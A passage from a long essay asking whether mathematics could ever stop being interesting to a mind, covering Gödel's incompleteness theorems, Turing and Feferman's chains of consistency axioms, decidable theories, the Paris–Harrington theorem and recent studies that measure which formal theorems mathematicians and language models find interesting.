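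That answer doesn't work for mathematics. A mind can check a proof using only the rules of its formal system, which it already has. A correct proof checker also has no bias about which proofs are valid, so it won't lead the learner towards a mistake. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis (2026)* argues that a system learning purely from itself can't systematically gain information about its subject, but the argument covers only systems that have no fresh data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed, independent checker. It therefore doesn't apply to a mind that tests its proofs against fixed rules, even if that mind never receives new data.

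A system can go wrong when it checks its answers only against each other. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a system in which one part wrote mathematics problems and another answered each one several times. The most common answer counted as correct, so a mistake shared by most of the answers would have counted as correct too. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 of 15 and began to decline in round 9.

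To anticipate this, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on each round's problems and answers and measured how much harder the next round's were for it to predict. The difference had fallen to zero by round 3. This measure isn't a reliable sign of learning, because gibberish would also be hard to predict. Still, the early fall to zero is consistent with the system having stopped producing anything new.

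Even a perfect proof checker can't determine which valid proofs are worth having. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes an AI judge that had to infer its own standards for assessing a conversation. Its judgements got worse, even though the material stayed the same, because nothing outside it corrected those standards. A mind that relied only on its own taste in theorems might get worse at choosing them in the same way, even if all its proofs were correct.

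### What an unlimited reasoner would find new

All these ways of producing novelty depend on a mind's limits. A reasoner that instantly saw everything that followed from what it knew would learn nothing from a sudoku once it had read the clues. A short program can find perfect chess moves by examining every line of play to the end, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. The unlimited reasoner would already know those moves, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's millions of parameters. A pseudorandom generator would surprise it only until it had read enough of the output to identify the seed.

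This reasoner could still learn things that didn't follow from what it knew, such as the starting state of a universe, the results of the four coin tosses that nobody called out, or possibly a mathematical truth that its axioms left open. Apart from that last possibility, premise 2 is true of this reasoner, and it would need the outside world to stay interested.

No physical mind is like this about everything, but people come close with very small subjects. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions, and most adults find it dull because they can see how every game will go. A sufficiently powerful mind might feel the same about chess and would need a harder subject.

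## Whether mathematical truths run out

Noughts and crosses runs out because it has a limited number of positions. Arithmetic has no such limit, but even the simple stroke system for adding whole numbers has an endless supply of truths. An adult can master noughts and crosses completely. To master the whole of arithmetic in the same way, a mind would have to settle on a fixed set of axioms and rules from which every answer follows. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that this is impossible.

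### Gödel's first theorem

The standard axioms for the whole numbers, called Peano Arithmetic (PA), give the basic properties of zero, counting up by one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. A system is consistent if it never contains proofs of both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it contains a proof of one or the other for every statement in its language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete.

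To prove this, Gödel gave each symbol a number and then coded whole strings of symbols, and whole proofs, as single numbers. The claim that a certain string has a proof in the system $S$ then becomes a claim about numbers, much like the claim that 91 is prime. He went on to construct a sentence $G$ for which $S$ contains a proof of this equivalence:

$$G \leftrightarrow \text{“}G\text{ has no proof in }S\text{”}$$

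If $S$ contained a proof of $G$, it would also contain a proof that $G$ has a proof in $S$, because checking a proof is a routine calculation that can be carried out inside $S$. By the equivalence, $S$ would then contain a proof of not-$G$ and be inconsistent. So if $S$ is consistent, $G$ has no proof in $S$ and is therefore true. Showing that not-$G$ also has no proof in $S$ requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this stronger assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

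A statement with no proof in one system always has a proof in another, if only in the system that takes it as an axiom, so the theorem doesn't show that some truths have no proof at all. But adding $G$ to $S$ produces a new system with an unprovable sentence of its own. No consistent list of axioms avoids this, as long as a machine can recognise which statements are on the list.

Gödel's second theorem gives a more meaningful example. If $S$ is consistent, then $\text{Con}(S)$, the statement that $S$ is consistent, has no proof in $S$. Most discussions of endless mathematics draw on this theorem.

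### The Gibbs lecture

Gödel spoke of the "incompletability or inexhaustibility of mathematics" in his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society at Brown University on 26 December 1951 (quoted in Barcsák 2025, *The Ethics of Logic*). His main illustration was set theory. Once someone has written down axioms for sets up to a certain level, she can see that all those sets together could form a starting point for further sets. This gives her the next axiom, and she can repeat the process without end.

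Gödel was talking about truths and axioms, and he didn't suggest that mathematicians had much use for most of them. He estimated that the first three levels of the hierarchy contained 99.9% of the mathematics of his day. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, places most of it at the second level, which deals with sets of whole numbers. He also conjectured that a system no stronger than PA is enough for all the mathematics scientists currently apply.

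Gödel's better-known conclusion in the lecture was that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number equations. Suppose a single machine could print everything a mind will ever be able to prove. Its output would be the theorems of one formal system. Some true statement would be missing from that output, and the mind could never prove that statement by any means. Gödel noted that both alternatives might be true.

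J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose later argued for the first half on its own. They said that for any system proposed as a model of the mind, we can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the system contains no proof of it. The usual reply, which Barcsák recounts, is that we know only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system contains a proof of that conditional too.

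So the theorem doesn't settle whether we are machines. If we are, everything we could ever prove fits into one system, and there are some questions we can never answer. We would still never run out of theorems to prove, because that system has infinitely many.

### Adding consistency again and again

The second theorem suggests a way to keep extending what one knows. Someone who trusts PA should also trust that PA is consistent, so she can add $\text{Con}(\text{PA})$ as an axiom. The same reasoning applies to the result:

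$$T_0=\text{PA},\qquad T_{n+1}=T_n+\text{Con}(T_n)$$

*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains that the second theorem makes each system in this chain strictly stronger than the one before. The chain needs no outside data. Even the unlimited reasoner would gain something at each step if it started with only the axioms and then came to trust them.

Alan Turing extended the chain past all the finite steps in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He pooled the axioms of $T_0, T_1, T_2$ and so on into a single system $T_\omega$, where $\omega$ (omega) is the first position after all the finite ones. Then $T_{\omega+1}$ adds $\text{Con}(T_\omega)$, and the chain continues. Turing proved that if a statement says every number has some property that can be checked by calculation, as Fermat's last theorem does, and the statement is true, then some version of the chain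 contains a proof of it by step $\omega+1$.

The words "some version" matter because a consistency statement has to describe the axioms it is about, and since there are infinitely many, the description can be made to depend on the theorem to be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that the same trick works without any chain. Let $T'$ be the system that has all the axioms of PA and, only if Fermat's last theorem is false, the additional axiom 0 = 1. The theorem is true, so $T'$ has the same axioms as PA. But if it were false, a calculation would eventually find a counterexample and $T'$ would be inconsistent. Fermat's last theorem therefore follows in a few lines from PA and $\text{Con}(T')$. In 1939, however, nobody could tell that $T'$ had the same axioms as PA, because that required knowing that the theorem was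 true. Turing saw this and wrote that his result "as usual is of no value".

He also conjectured that a stronger kind of new axiom would reach every truth of arithmetic, including more complicated ones. For each statement, this axiom says that if the statement has a proof in $T$, it is true. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but proved that it holds for a slightly stronger axiom, called uniform reflection:

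$$\forall n\,\big(\text{if } T \text{ contains a proof of } P(n),\ \text{then } P(n)\big)$$

for each property $P$ that one can express in arithmetic. Suppose someone shows that $T$ contains a separate proof of $P(0)$, of $P(1)$ and so on for every number. Uniform reflection lets her conclude that all numbers have the property, whereas Turing's axiom deals with only one statement at a time.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found the best possible limits on how far along the chain one must go. A true statement of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$…" needs a chain of length at most $\omega+1$. If the pattern continues to five such phrases, the limit is $\omega^2+1$, and with seven it is $\omega^3+1$. They regard the existence of such limits as bad news for Turing's hope of ranking theorems by "depth", with deeper theorems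 needing longer chains. A mind might have used such a ranking to judge how much serious mathematics lay ahead. But with contrived descriptions, even the hardest theorems turn up early. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that the idea works better for "natural" descriptions, but that nobody has managed to define them.

Feferman's theorem also gives each truth its own chain rather than one chain for all of them, and choosing the right chain is at least as hard as finding out whether the statement is true. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single chain could contain every truth of even the simple kind that Turing considered, because it would then be a system of the sort that Gödel ruled out.

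In *Progressions of theories*, an exchange on a mailing list for logicians, one contributor couldn't see how these completeness theorems could help us discuss what we can know. Another objected that the added axioms do play a role in Turing's proof. The example of $T'$ supports the first contributor, because it gets the same result without any real chain.

In *Inexhaustibility*, the logician Torkel Franzen (2003) makes a more modest argument. If we recognise a system of axioms as correct, we can always properly extend it by adding that it is consistent, which suggests that our mathematical knowledge is inexhaustible. This seems right, and it avoids Turing's circle because it concerns truths that we have reason to accept. But it doesn't show that we will ever reach a particular truth we care about. It also depends on our recognising the axioms as correct, so a mind that doubted PA would get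 no further by adding that PA is consistent.

Adding consistency statements one after another also doesn't guarantee much variety. Anyone who understands why $\text{Con}(T_0)$ is worth adding can write down the next axiom, or the thousandth, and already knows why to accept it. A learner rewarded for compression progress therefore gets nearly all of its reward at the beginning.

The chain is less repetitive higher up. Moving to $T_\omega$ takes a new idea, and so does finding a description for each much longer chain. No program can list all the correct descriptions without also listing wrong ones, so this part of the work never becomes routine. But the new ideas are about how to describe very long orderings, which might seem like a different subject to someone who hoped to learn more about prime numbers.

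### Equations that no single method settles

In 1936 Turing proved a result closely related to incompleteness, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. If such a program $H$ existed, someone could write a program $D$ that applies $H$ to $D$'s own code and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ would be wrong about $D$.

Gödel's conclusion follows from the fact that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a system had only true theorems and, for every program that runs forever, contained a proof that the program never halts. We could then find out whether any program halts by running it while searching through the system's proofs. Eventually, either the program would stop or the proof would appear. Since no such method exists, every system with only true theorems must lack such a proof for some program that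 never halts.

The same thing happens with ordinary-looking equations. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation for which one wants whole-number solutions. For example,

$$x^2-61y^2=1$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers, but the smallest is $x=1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y=226{,}153{,}980$. Someone who searched by trial and error might well give up and decide there wasn't one. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would tell, for any Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson did much of the work on this problem, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. For every program, they showed, one can write down an equation that has a solution exactly if the program halts.

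Any finite collection of methods can be combined into one by running them side by side. A mind that wanted to settle all Diophantine equations would therefore always need new methods. This is probably the best argument from logic that mathematics is endless, since the mind would need new *ideas* and not just more time. But it has little bearing on the equations mathematicians usually work on. According to Feferman, the equations from the proof have up to nine unknowns, or else degree four and many more unknowns, whereas the open questions in the literature tend to involve two or three unknowns or a low degree.

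It also doesn't identify any equation that nobody could ever settle. Anyone who proved that a certain system can't settle whether an equation has a solution would know that it has none, because a solution could be checked by a short calculation inside the system. *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010) distinguishes a statement that one system leaves open from a statement that every justified set of axioms leaves open. Gödel was quick to point out that his theorems gave no example of the second kind.

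### Stronger axioms, shorter proofs

New axioms can also shorten the proofs of truths that were already provable. In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs without limit. A later version of this speed-up theorem, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, applies to the chain above. For any function $f$ that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some theorem of $S$ has a proof of $k$ symbols in $S+\text{Con}(S)$, while its shortest proof in $S$ has more than $f(k)$ symbols. If $f(k)=10^k$, the proof in $S$ is too long for anyone to write down even when $k$ is modest.

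For any statement $\varphi$, consider "$S$ is consistent or $\varphi$". This has a very short proof in the stronger system, where its first half is an axiom. It has a proof in $S$ only if $\varphi$ follows from $S$ together with the denial of $\text{Con}(S)$. Suppose some $f$ limited how much longer the proofs in $S$ could be. A computer could then decide what follows from $S$ and that denial by checking every proof up to the limit. But the combination is consistent by the second theorem, and no consistent system with this much arithmetic has a decision method. Therefore no $f$ sets such a limit.

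For a mind with limited time, a truth whose shortest proof is hopelessly long is about as inaccessible as one with no proof. With a new axiom, such a mind can therefore learn something new even about questions its old axioms already settled. However, the theorems this argument guarantees all have the form "$S$ is consistent or $\varphi$", and they probably don't answer questions anyone was asking.

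### Subjects with a complete method

Gödel's theorem doesn't cover every branch of mathematics. In 1928 Moses Presburger, as an exercise for a seminar in Warsaw, studied the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. He found a method that turns any statement in this language into a combination of simple claims about remainders, which one can check. For example, the method can confirm that every whole number above 7 is a sum of threes and fives. The system is complete, and the method settles every question one can ask in it.

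Alfred Tarski, who ran the seminar, later did the same for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, and for a version of Euclid's geometry. The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers because no formula in Tarski's language picks out the whole numbers among the reals, so one can't use it to code proofs as Gödel did.

Both subjects contain infinitely many truths. Are they exhausted, now that mathematicians know a method for each? For the unlimited reasoner they are. Anyone slower has to carry out the method, and it can take absurdly long. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for some statements of length $n$, any method for Presburger's arithmetic takes at least

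$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps, where $c$ is a positive constant.

Tarski's method, published in 1948, can in principle determine how many balls in four-dimensional space can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. For example, 25 balls can do so exactly when a hundred real numbers, four for the centre of each ball, can satisfy certain inequalities. But the question stayed open until 2003, when Oleg Musin proved by a quite different argument that the maximum is 24. People were still learning about the subject more than half a century after a method for settling its questions had been published.

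A limited mind would therefore have endless things left to find out even without incompleteness. Feferman similarly points out that, whatever system mathematicians use, they will have proved only finitely many of its infinitely many theorems at any given time. In his experience, progress depends much more on using accepted principles ingeniously than on adopting new ones. This everyday inexhaustibility resembles the pi enthusiast's situation more than anything in Gödel's hierarchy does, although here too every theorem counts equally, including those in an endless list of sums.

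### An unprovable statement about parties

The sentences that Gödel and Turing used are about formal systems, and people often complain that logicians contrived them. The Paris–Harrington theorem gives a better example. It starts from the party of six, which always includes three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. Frank Ramsey had proved a much more general result, which replaces the three guests with any number $k$, the pairs with groups of any size $n$, and the two kinds of pair with any number $r$ of kinds of group. A large enough party always includes $k$ guests among whom all the groups of size $n$ are of the same kind.

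In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington added one condition. They numbered the guests from 1 and required the chosen set to have at least as many members as its lowest number. Guests 3, 8 and 20 would qualify, but guests 4, 8 and 20 would need a fourth member. A version of Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets implies that a large enough party still always exists. For any particular $k$, $n$ and $r$, one can prove this in PA by finding a large enough party and checking every case. But the general statement has no proof in PA if PA is consistent, because that statement implies $\text{Con}(\text{PA})$.

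Someone who had never heard of a formal system could understand this statement and wonder whether it was true. It differs from Ramsey's theorem by only one extra condition, so she would have no reason to expect it to need stronger principles. The next consistency statement in Turing's chain has neither of these attractions.

Even so, logicians found the extra condition while looking for an unprovable statement. They have since found similar statements for stronger systems, again by altering known results. Feferman wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet found an unprovable statement of this form that mathematicians had already conjectured for its own sake. He was also wary of Harvey Friedman's search for simple statements that require very strong axioms about infinite sets. Proving such a statement may require only the assumption that those axioms are consistent, in a slightly strengthened sense,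 and one can believe that without believing the axioms.

To stay interested forever, a mind would need endlessly many statements at least as good as this one, and would have to learn something new from each. Gödel's theorem guarantees only that there will always be another truth, which could be just the next consistency statement.

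## Whether interesting mathematics runs out

A mind that could look forward only to the next consistency statement would never run out of truths, but it would find very little to interest it. When Porter raised this doubt about numbers in 1997, people could answer only from their own taste. Computer-checked libraries now contain hundreds of thousands of theorems, so researchers can measure what the most valued ones have in common.

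### Mathematics that compresses well

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) distinguish between formal mathematics, which is all valid deductions from given axioms, and human mathematics, the tiny part that people find and value. They argue that human mathematics is the part people can compress, by naming things and using the names in further definitions. For example, "prime" is short for a longer phrase about divisors, and it lets us state the Goldbach conjecture in one line: every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

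Their model for this is the way we write numbers. Someone who can only make strokes needs 999,999 of them to write 999,999. If she also has symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, she needs nine of each and nine strokes, or 54 symbols in all. With a symbol for every power of $b$, the number $x$ never takes more than

$$(b-1)\,(\lfloor \log_b x \rfloor + 1)$$

symbols, so a handful of names saves an enormous amount of writing.

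This works because strokes are all alike, so there is only one row of each length. Arbitrary strings of letters are much harder to shorten. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of a thousand *a*s and *b*s, and a dictionary of manageable size can contain names for very few of them. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of named strings of each length grows only as a power of that length, the names shorten the worst strings by at most a constant factor. Doing much better would require a dictionary that grows exponentially.

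They then checked which pattern real mathematics follows, using Mathlib, a library written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The October 2025 version they used contained about 464,000 definitions and theorems. They compared each one's length as written with its length after replacing every name by its definition until only basic symbols remained. For example, if one definition uses three basic symbols, a second uses the first twice and a third uses the second twice, their full lengths are 3, 6 and 12. The depth of an entry is the number of layers in its longest chain of definitions.

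The typical full length roughly doubled with each of about 300 layers, while the typical written length mostly stayed between 50 and 120 words and symbols. One theorem in algebraic geometry expands to about $10^{104}$ basic symbols. These measurements fit the model of written numbers much better than the model of arbitrary strings.

But dull mathematics can have the same shape. Let $P_1$ mean "$P$ and $P$", let $P_2$ mean "$P_1$ and $P_1$", and so on. Each definition is three words long, and $P_{300}$ expands to $2^{300}$ copies of $P$, but the definitions become dull after the second. Similarly, in written numbers there is always another power of ten to name, but anyone who understands the first few learns nothing from the fifty-seventh. Mathematics could therefore stay compressible forever and still run out of new ideas.

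Aksenov and colleagues found a counterexample to one of their own measures of interest, the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. The statement that a system contains no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than $k$ symbols can be short even when $k$ is enormous, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. But Pavel Pudlák proved in the 1980s that in any sufficiently rich consistent system, a proof of this statement takes at least about $\sqrt{k}$ symbols. By this measure, ever larger values of $k$ give an endless supply of extremely interesting theorems. But they are nearly all the same theorem, and Aksenov and colleagues doubt that many people would find any one of them that interesting.

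They suggest correcting the measure with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A theorem would then score highly if other high-scoring results depended on it.

### What mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested measures like these against choices that mathematicians had already made. He took 237,115 theorems from a later version of Mathlib and recorded three kinds of choice. Contributors list the main results at the top of many files, and these lists include 3,205 theorems. Curators keep lists of famous or standard theorems. Finally, 1,684 theorems have a name in their notes, such as "Fermat's little theorem". The three groups barely overlap.

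For each theorem, Gangloff calculated 15 features that anyone could know as soon as the proof was finished. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to it, the depth of the chain of earlier results beneath it and the range of subfields the proof draws on. He then looked for the weights $w_1,\dots,w_{15}$ that made the score

$$I(x) = w_1\varphi_1(x) + \dots + w_{15}\varphi_{15}(x)$$

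best separate the chosen theorems from the rest, where $\varphi_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ for theorem $x$. He tested the weights on files he had not used to fit them. The measure of success, called AUROC, is the probability that a chosen theorem scores higher than one from the same subfield that was not chosen. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
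|---|---|---|---|
| All features, with separate weights for each group | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All features, with one shared set of weights | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| Depth alone | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| Difference from earlier results alone | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Difference from the results its proof uses alone | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The shared weights do nearly as well as the separate ones. For main results, the separate weights beat guessing by 0.283 and the shared weights by 0.258, which is 91% of that margin. The shared weights keep 98% of the margin for named theorems and 99% for curated lists. They give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields.

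Novelty matters surprisingly little. Gangloff used a language model to measure novelty as the difference in meaning between a theorem and the most similar earlier result. Its shared weight is positive, and its weight for main results alone is +0.36, so a theorem one standard deviation more novel than another, and otherwise the same, has about 1.4 times the odds of being a main result. By comparison, depth has a weight of +1.16 for curated lists, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. As the table shows, novelty alone predicts the choices only slightly better than guessing.

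A theorem's difference from the results used in its proof has a negative shared weight, so mathematicians tend to single out theorems that resemble a result used in the theorem's own proof. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite effect, but the scores in the table agree with the negative weight.

Mathematicians may still need novelty. A theorem that repeated another would have little chance of getting into the library, so nearly all the theorems Gangloff compared were new when someone added them. His measure also compares a theorem with the library, not with what a particular reader knows. The result suggests that among theorems that are all somewhat new, people choose the ones with more structure behind them. This fits the idea that interest needs *learnable* novelty, though readers don't always learn much from a deep proof.

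Gangloff's results also count against the PageRank suggestion, at least for theorems. Adding information about how later results used a theorem, including a PageRank score, changed the predictions by at most 0.003. For definitions, however, how much people used a definition predicted whether it appeared among a file's main definitions (0.677) better than its form did (0.609). If new concepts keep mathematics interesting, its future is hard to forecast, because nobody can see a concept's value until people have worked with it.

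Some of these preferences extend beyond one community. On a famous list of a hundred theorems, Mathlib's shared weights scored 0.769 in Metamath, almost as well as the 0.778 scored by weights fitted to Metamath itself, although the two libraries have different logics and contributors. But the shared weights ranked Metamath's elementary named laws, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results. Gangloff also found small personal preferences in the results that 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, and these preferences stayed fairly stable from one half of an author's papers to the other.

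None of this shows how many interesting theorems remain to be found. Every good theorem is surrounded by special cases, weaker versions and pointless generalisations, and a measure that doesn't distinguish the theorem from these variants will count far too many. Gangloff had a language model write such variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems. Features that excluded clues from the surrounding text identified the real theorem in its group 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage did not extend to kinds of variant that he left out of the fitting.

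### Whether people agree about interest

Gangloff studied the choices of people who already know a lot of mathematics. For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues recruited a wider group of 63 people online and showed them problems from school competitions. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems, which included altered versions of the originals and a deliberately dull sum, 28 + 13.

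The models predicted people's average ratings fairly well. Their averages accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the human averages, while the averages from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's. But most models did not reproduce the range of human opinion. Making one half's ratings match the other half's would require moving them by 9.5 points on average. Matching the human ratings would require moving the closest model's ratings by 12.4 points, and those of the other eleven by 15.6 to 21.9. Similarly, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad disagreed widely about how much qualities such as elegance matter, whereas most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

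People also distinguished interest from difficulty much more than the models did. Differences in difficulty accounted for about 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, but 90% or more for the reasoning models. An endless supply of harder problems would therefore not guarantee that people stayed interested, though it would be more likely to interest a mind whose interest worked like those models' ratings.

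In a smaller experiment, Mishra and colleagues took problems that three of the models had written, removed the faulty ones, and asked 30 people to rate the rest. The average ratings were between 59 and 63 out of 100, so new and reasonably interesting problems are not very hard to produce. But each person saw only about a dozen problems, far too few to show whether people would still find them interesting after thousands.

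### The case for thinning out

Porter suggested that interesting facts might never end but get ever harder to reach. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after technology has solved our practical problems. He expects what he calls objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of superintelligence. It might stay very high for a decade or so, then gradually fall far below its level in even the more stagnant periods of history, because people and machines may already have made the most important discoveries. Nobody can now be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because it was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

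This differs from his position in 1997, when he told Porter that facts are interesting for somebody and not in themselves. The two positions can be reconciled if "objective" refers to the importance of a discovery and not to how it feels to make one. In that case, a theorem that had long stopped being important news might still fascinate a student in the distant future.

A rough formula shows why later theorems might take more work. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, estimate the time it takes to find a proof as

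$$T \approx b^{\alpha m}$$

where $m$ is the length of the shortest proof, $b$ is the effective number of choices at each step and $\alpha$ is a constant close to 1. The longest proof that a mind can usually find therefore grows only with the logarithm of its working time. If each extra step multiplies the time by 1.1, a thousand times as much work extends the limit by about 72 steps. The main way round this is to find a new concept that makes the proof itself shorter. The formula predicts severe diminishing returns only for a mind that has stopped finding such concepts.

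Record statistics give another picture of thinning out. Suppose that each new theorem has a score for depth, and that a mind cares only about a theorem that beats all the earlier ones. Suppose too that the scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with no ties. Each of the first $n$ theorems is equally likely to be the best so far, so the $n$th sets a record with probability $1/n$. The expected number of records in $n$ draws is

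$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

This comes to about 7.5 records in a thousand draws, 14.4 in a million and 21.3 in a billion. The total has no upper limit, so records never end, but they become extremely rare. After a million draws, the next million have an even chance of containing no record.

The size of the improvements depends on the distribution of scores. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each record closes half of the remaining gap on average, and the improvements soon become too small to notice. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, each record beats the last by the same amount on average. A mind could then expect equally large improvements forever, but would have to wait longer and longer for them.

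### Minds that grow

The model assumes that the thousandth draw comes from the same distribution as the first, and Yudkowsky in effect denies this. He accepts that learning uses up what there is to learn. *Complex Novelty* uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. A beginner who solves one unaided may discover the idea of an operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. She may also discover parity, which explains why some arrangements are impossible. The second scrambled cube teaches her much less, and even a four-dimensional version might contain nothing so fundamental. A cleverer solver learns these lessons faster, so intelligence can seem to leave less fun to be had.

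Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy to be interesting, and others that were impossible become merely very difficult. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the general study of operations like the cube's moves. If a mind's intelligence can also increase, it can reach insights that no amount of experience would have given it before. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind would have to leave each level after exploring only a tiny part of what that level offered.

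He had made a bolder claim in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page he later marked as obsolete. He wrote that each increase in intelligence opens up a larger space of new problems than it closes, and that the step from apes to humans seems to show this space growing exponentially. He admitted that he had no mathematical theory to support this. One step between species is also very little evidence about the next thousand, especially when humans are the ones comparing their own fun with that of apes.

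Yudkowsky also considers that his argument could fail if there are only so many insights as deep as parity. A mind might collect them all, then the shallower ones, and have nothing left to enjoy but discoveries such as 845 times 109 being 92,105. His reply uses a version of the busy beaver function that gives the most steps a program with a given number of internal states can run before halting. For one to five states, the values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can calculate the value for every number of states, so a mind that worked them out one after another would keep meeting behaviour that no earlier summary covered.

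He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems fair. Like incompleteness, it shows that no fixed method is enough, but not that the new methods would be worth having. He also accepts that someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger machines. A commenter put the same doubt more strongly, writing that solving one more random and irrelevant mathematical problem is no better than making one more table leg. The commenter also imagined minds that can copy insights directly from each other. An insight would then have to be new to everyone to be worth working for, and there might not be enough natural problems for everyone.

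### Untouched directions

Another argument for endless interest is that every idea recombines earlier ones, so the supply grows as we use it. A stock of 100 ideas yields 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ combinations of all sizes, and each good combination adds another idea to the stock. If this is right, Bostrom is wrong to expect the important discoveries to run low.

However, counting combinations greatly exaggerates the supply of interesting mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues describe starting with a few propositions and, at each step, joining every pair from the previous step with "and". Ten propositions become roughly 100, then 10,000, and after five steps about $10^{32}$. If the original ten are true, all the resulting propositions are true but useless. The argument from recombination works only if new *interesting* combinations keep appearing, and their number could level off while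 the total keeps growing rapidly.

Barkeshli and colleagues think people will always have new mathematics to explore. However many AI agents work on mathematics, their computing power will be limited, and the possibilities multiply so quickly that the agents will almost certainly leave many directions unexplored. This is a good answer to the worry that machines will explore everything first. It is a weaker answer to the worry about boredom, because some of those directions may be unexplored because they are uninteresting, like the propositions made by joining others with "and".

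How much interesting mathematics is left also depends on whether separate traditions would arrive at the same mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine two groups of mathematicians who can each question an all-knowing oracle but can't communicate with each other. The groups might discover much the same mathematics, or they might increasingly diverge. If they diverged, a civilisation that had exhausted its own tradition could still have others to explore. Gangloff's finding that different communities share some preferences is some evidence that traditions would converge, but those communities learned from the same teachers and textbooks.

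An old joke seems to prove that interesting numbers can't run out. If some whole numbers were uninteresting, one of them would be the smallest, but being the smallest uninteresting number would surely make it interesting. So every whole number is interesting. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, the mathematician Edwin Beckenbach first discussed this paradox and Martin Gardner made it popular.

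The trick works much less well the second time. If the first dull number is interesting only because it comes first, the next is interesting only as the first dull number after that one, and the thousandth is hardly interesting at all. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that interest must fade gradually, without a sharp cutoff, and they think the same is true of human mathematics as a whole. Gradual fading is compatible with Porter's doubt. If each number in the series were half as interesting as the one before, none would be completely dull, but all the numbers after the first would together be no more interesting than the first.

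### How mathematicians avoid the dull parts

Most of mathematics is dull, but that matters less if mathematicians are good at avoiding the dull parts. In *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, the essayist Gwern compares them with speedrunners, people who compete to finish video games as fast as possible. Speedrunners never run out of challenges because they can always add a rule, such as playing *Super Mario 64* without fully pressing the jump button. But what they discover usually depends on an accident in one game's code and is useless anywhere else. Mathematicians also make up new puzzles by changing old ones, yet their results keep proving useful in unexpected places. For example, the study of how to factor large numbers turned out to matter for the security of encrypted email.

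Gwern explains this by selection. Mathematicians whose taste leads them to simple problems with reusable answers attract students and imitators, who inherit that taste. Those who choose badly attract few followers, and when a subject has little left to offer, people leave it for another. The process needs only occasional feedback from the real world to stay on course. After many generations, mathematicians have a good sense of which problems are worth their time, even if they can't explain it.

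This would explain why mathematics still seems lively after more than two thousand years, but it makes that liveliness less reassuring. We hear much more about the subjects people are still working on than about those they have abandoned. Mathematicians could keep moving to fresh subjects, and report that all was well, until very few fresh subjects were left. Gwern says that there are indefinitely many suitable kinds of problem but gives no argument for this.

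Perhaps interest doesn't require reusable results either. Some of the speedrunners spend years on discoveries that will never matter outside one game, and they seem very interested. If a mind can be interested in mathematics in the same way, it has much more to choose from than Gwern's selected problems, though it still needs to learn something from each new constraint.

### What the two sides dispute

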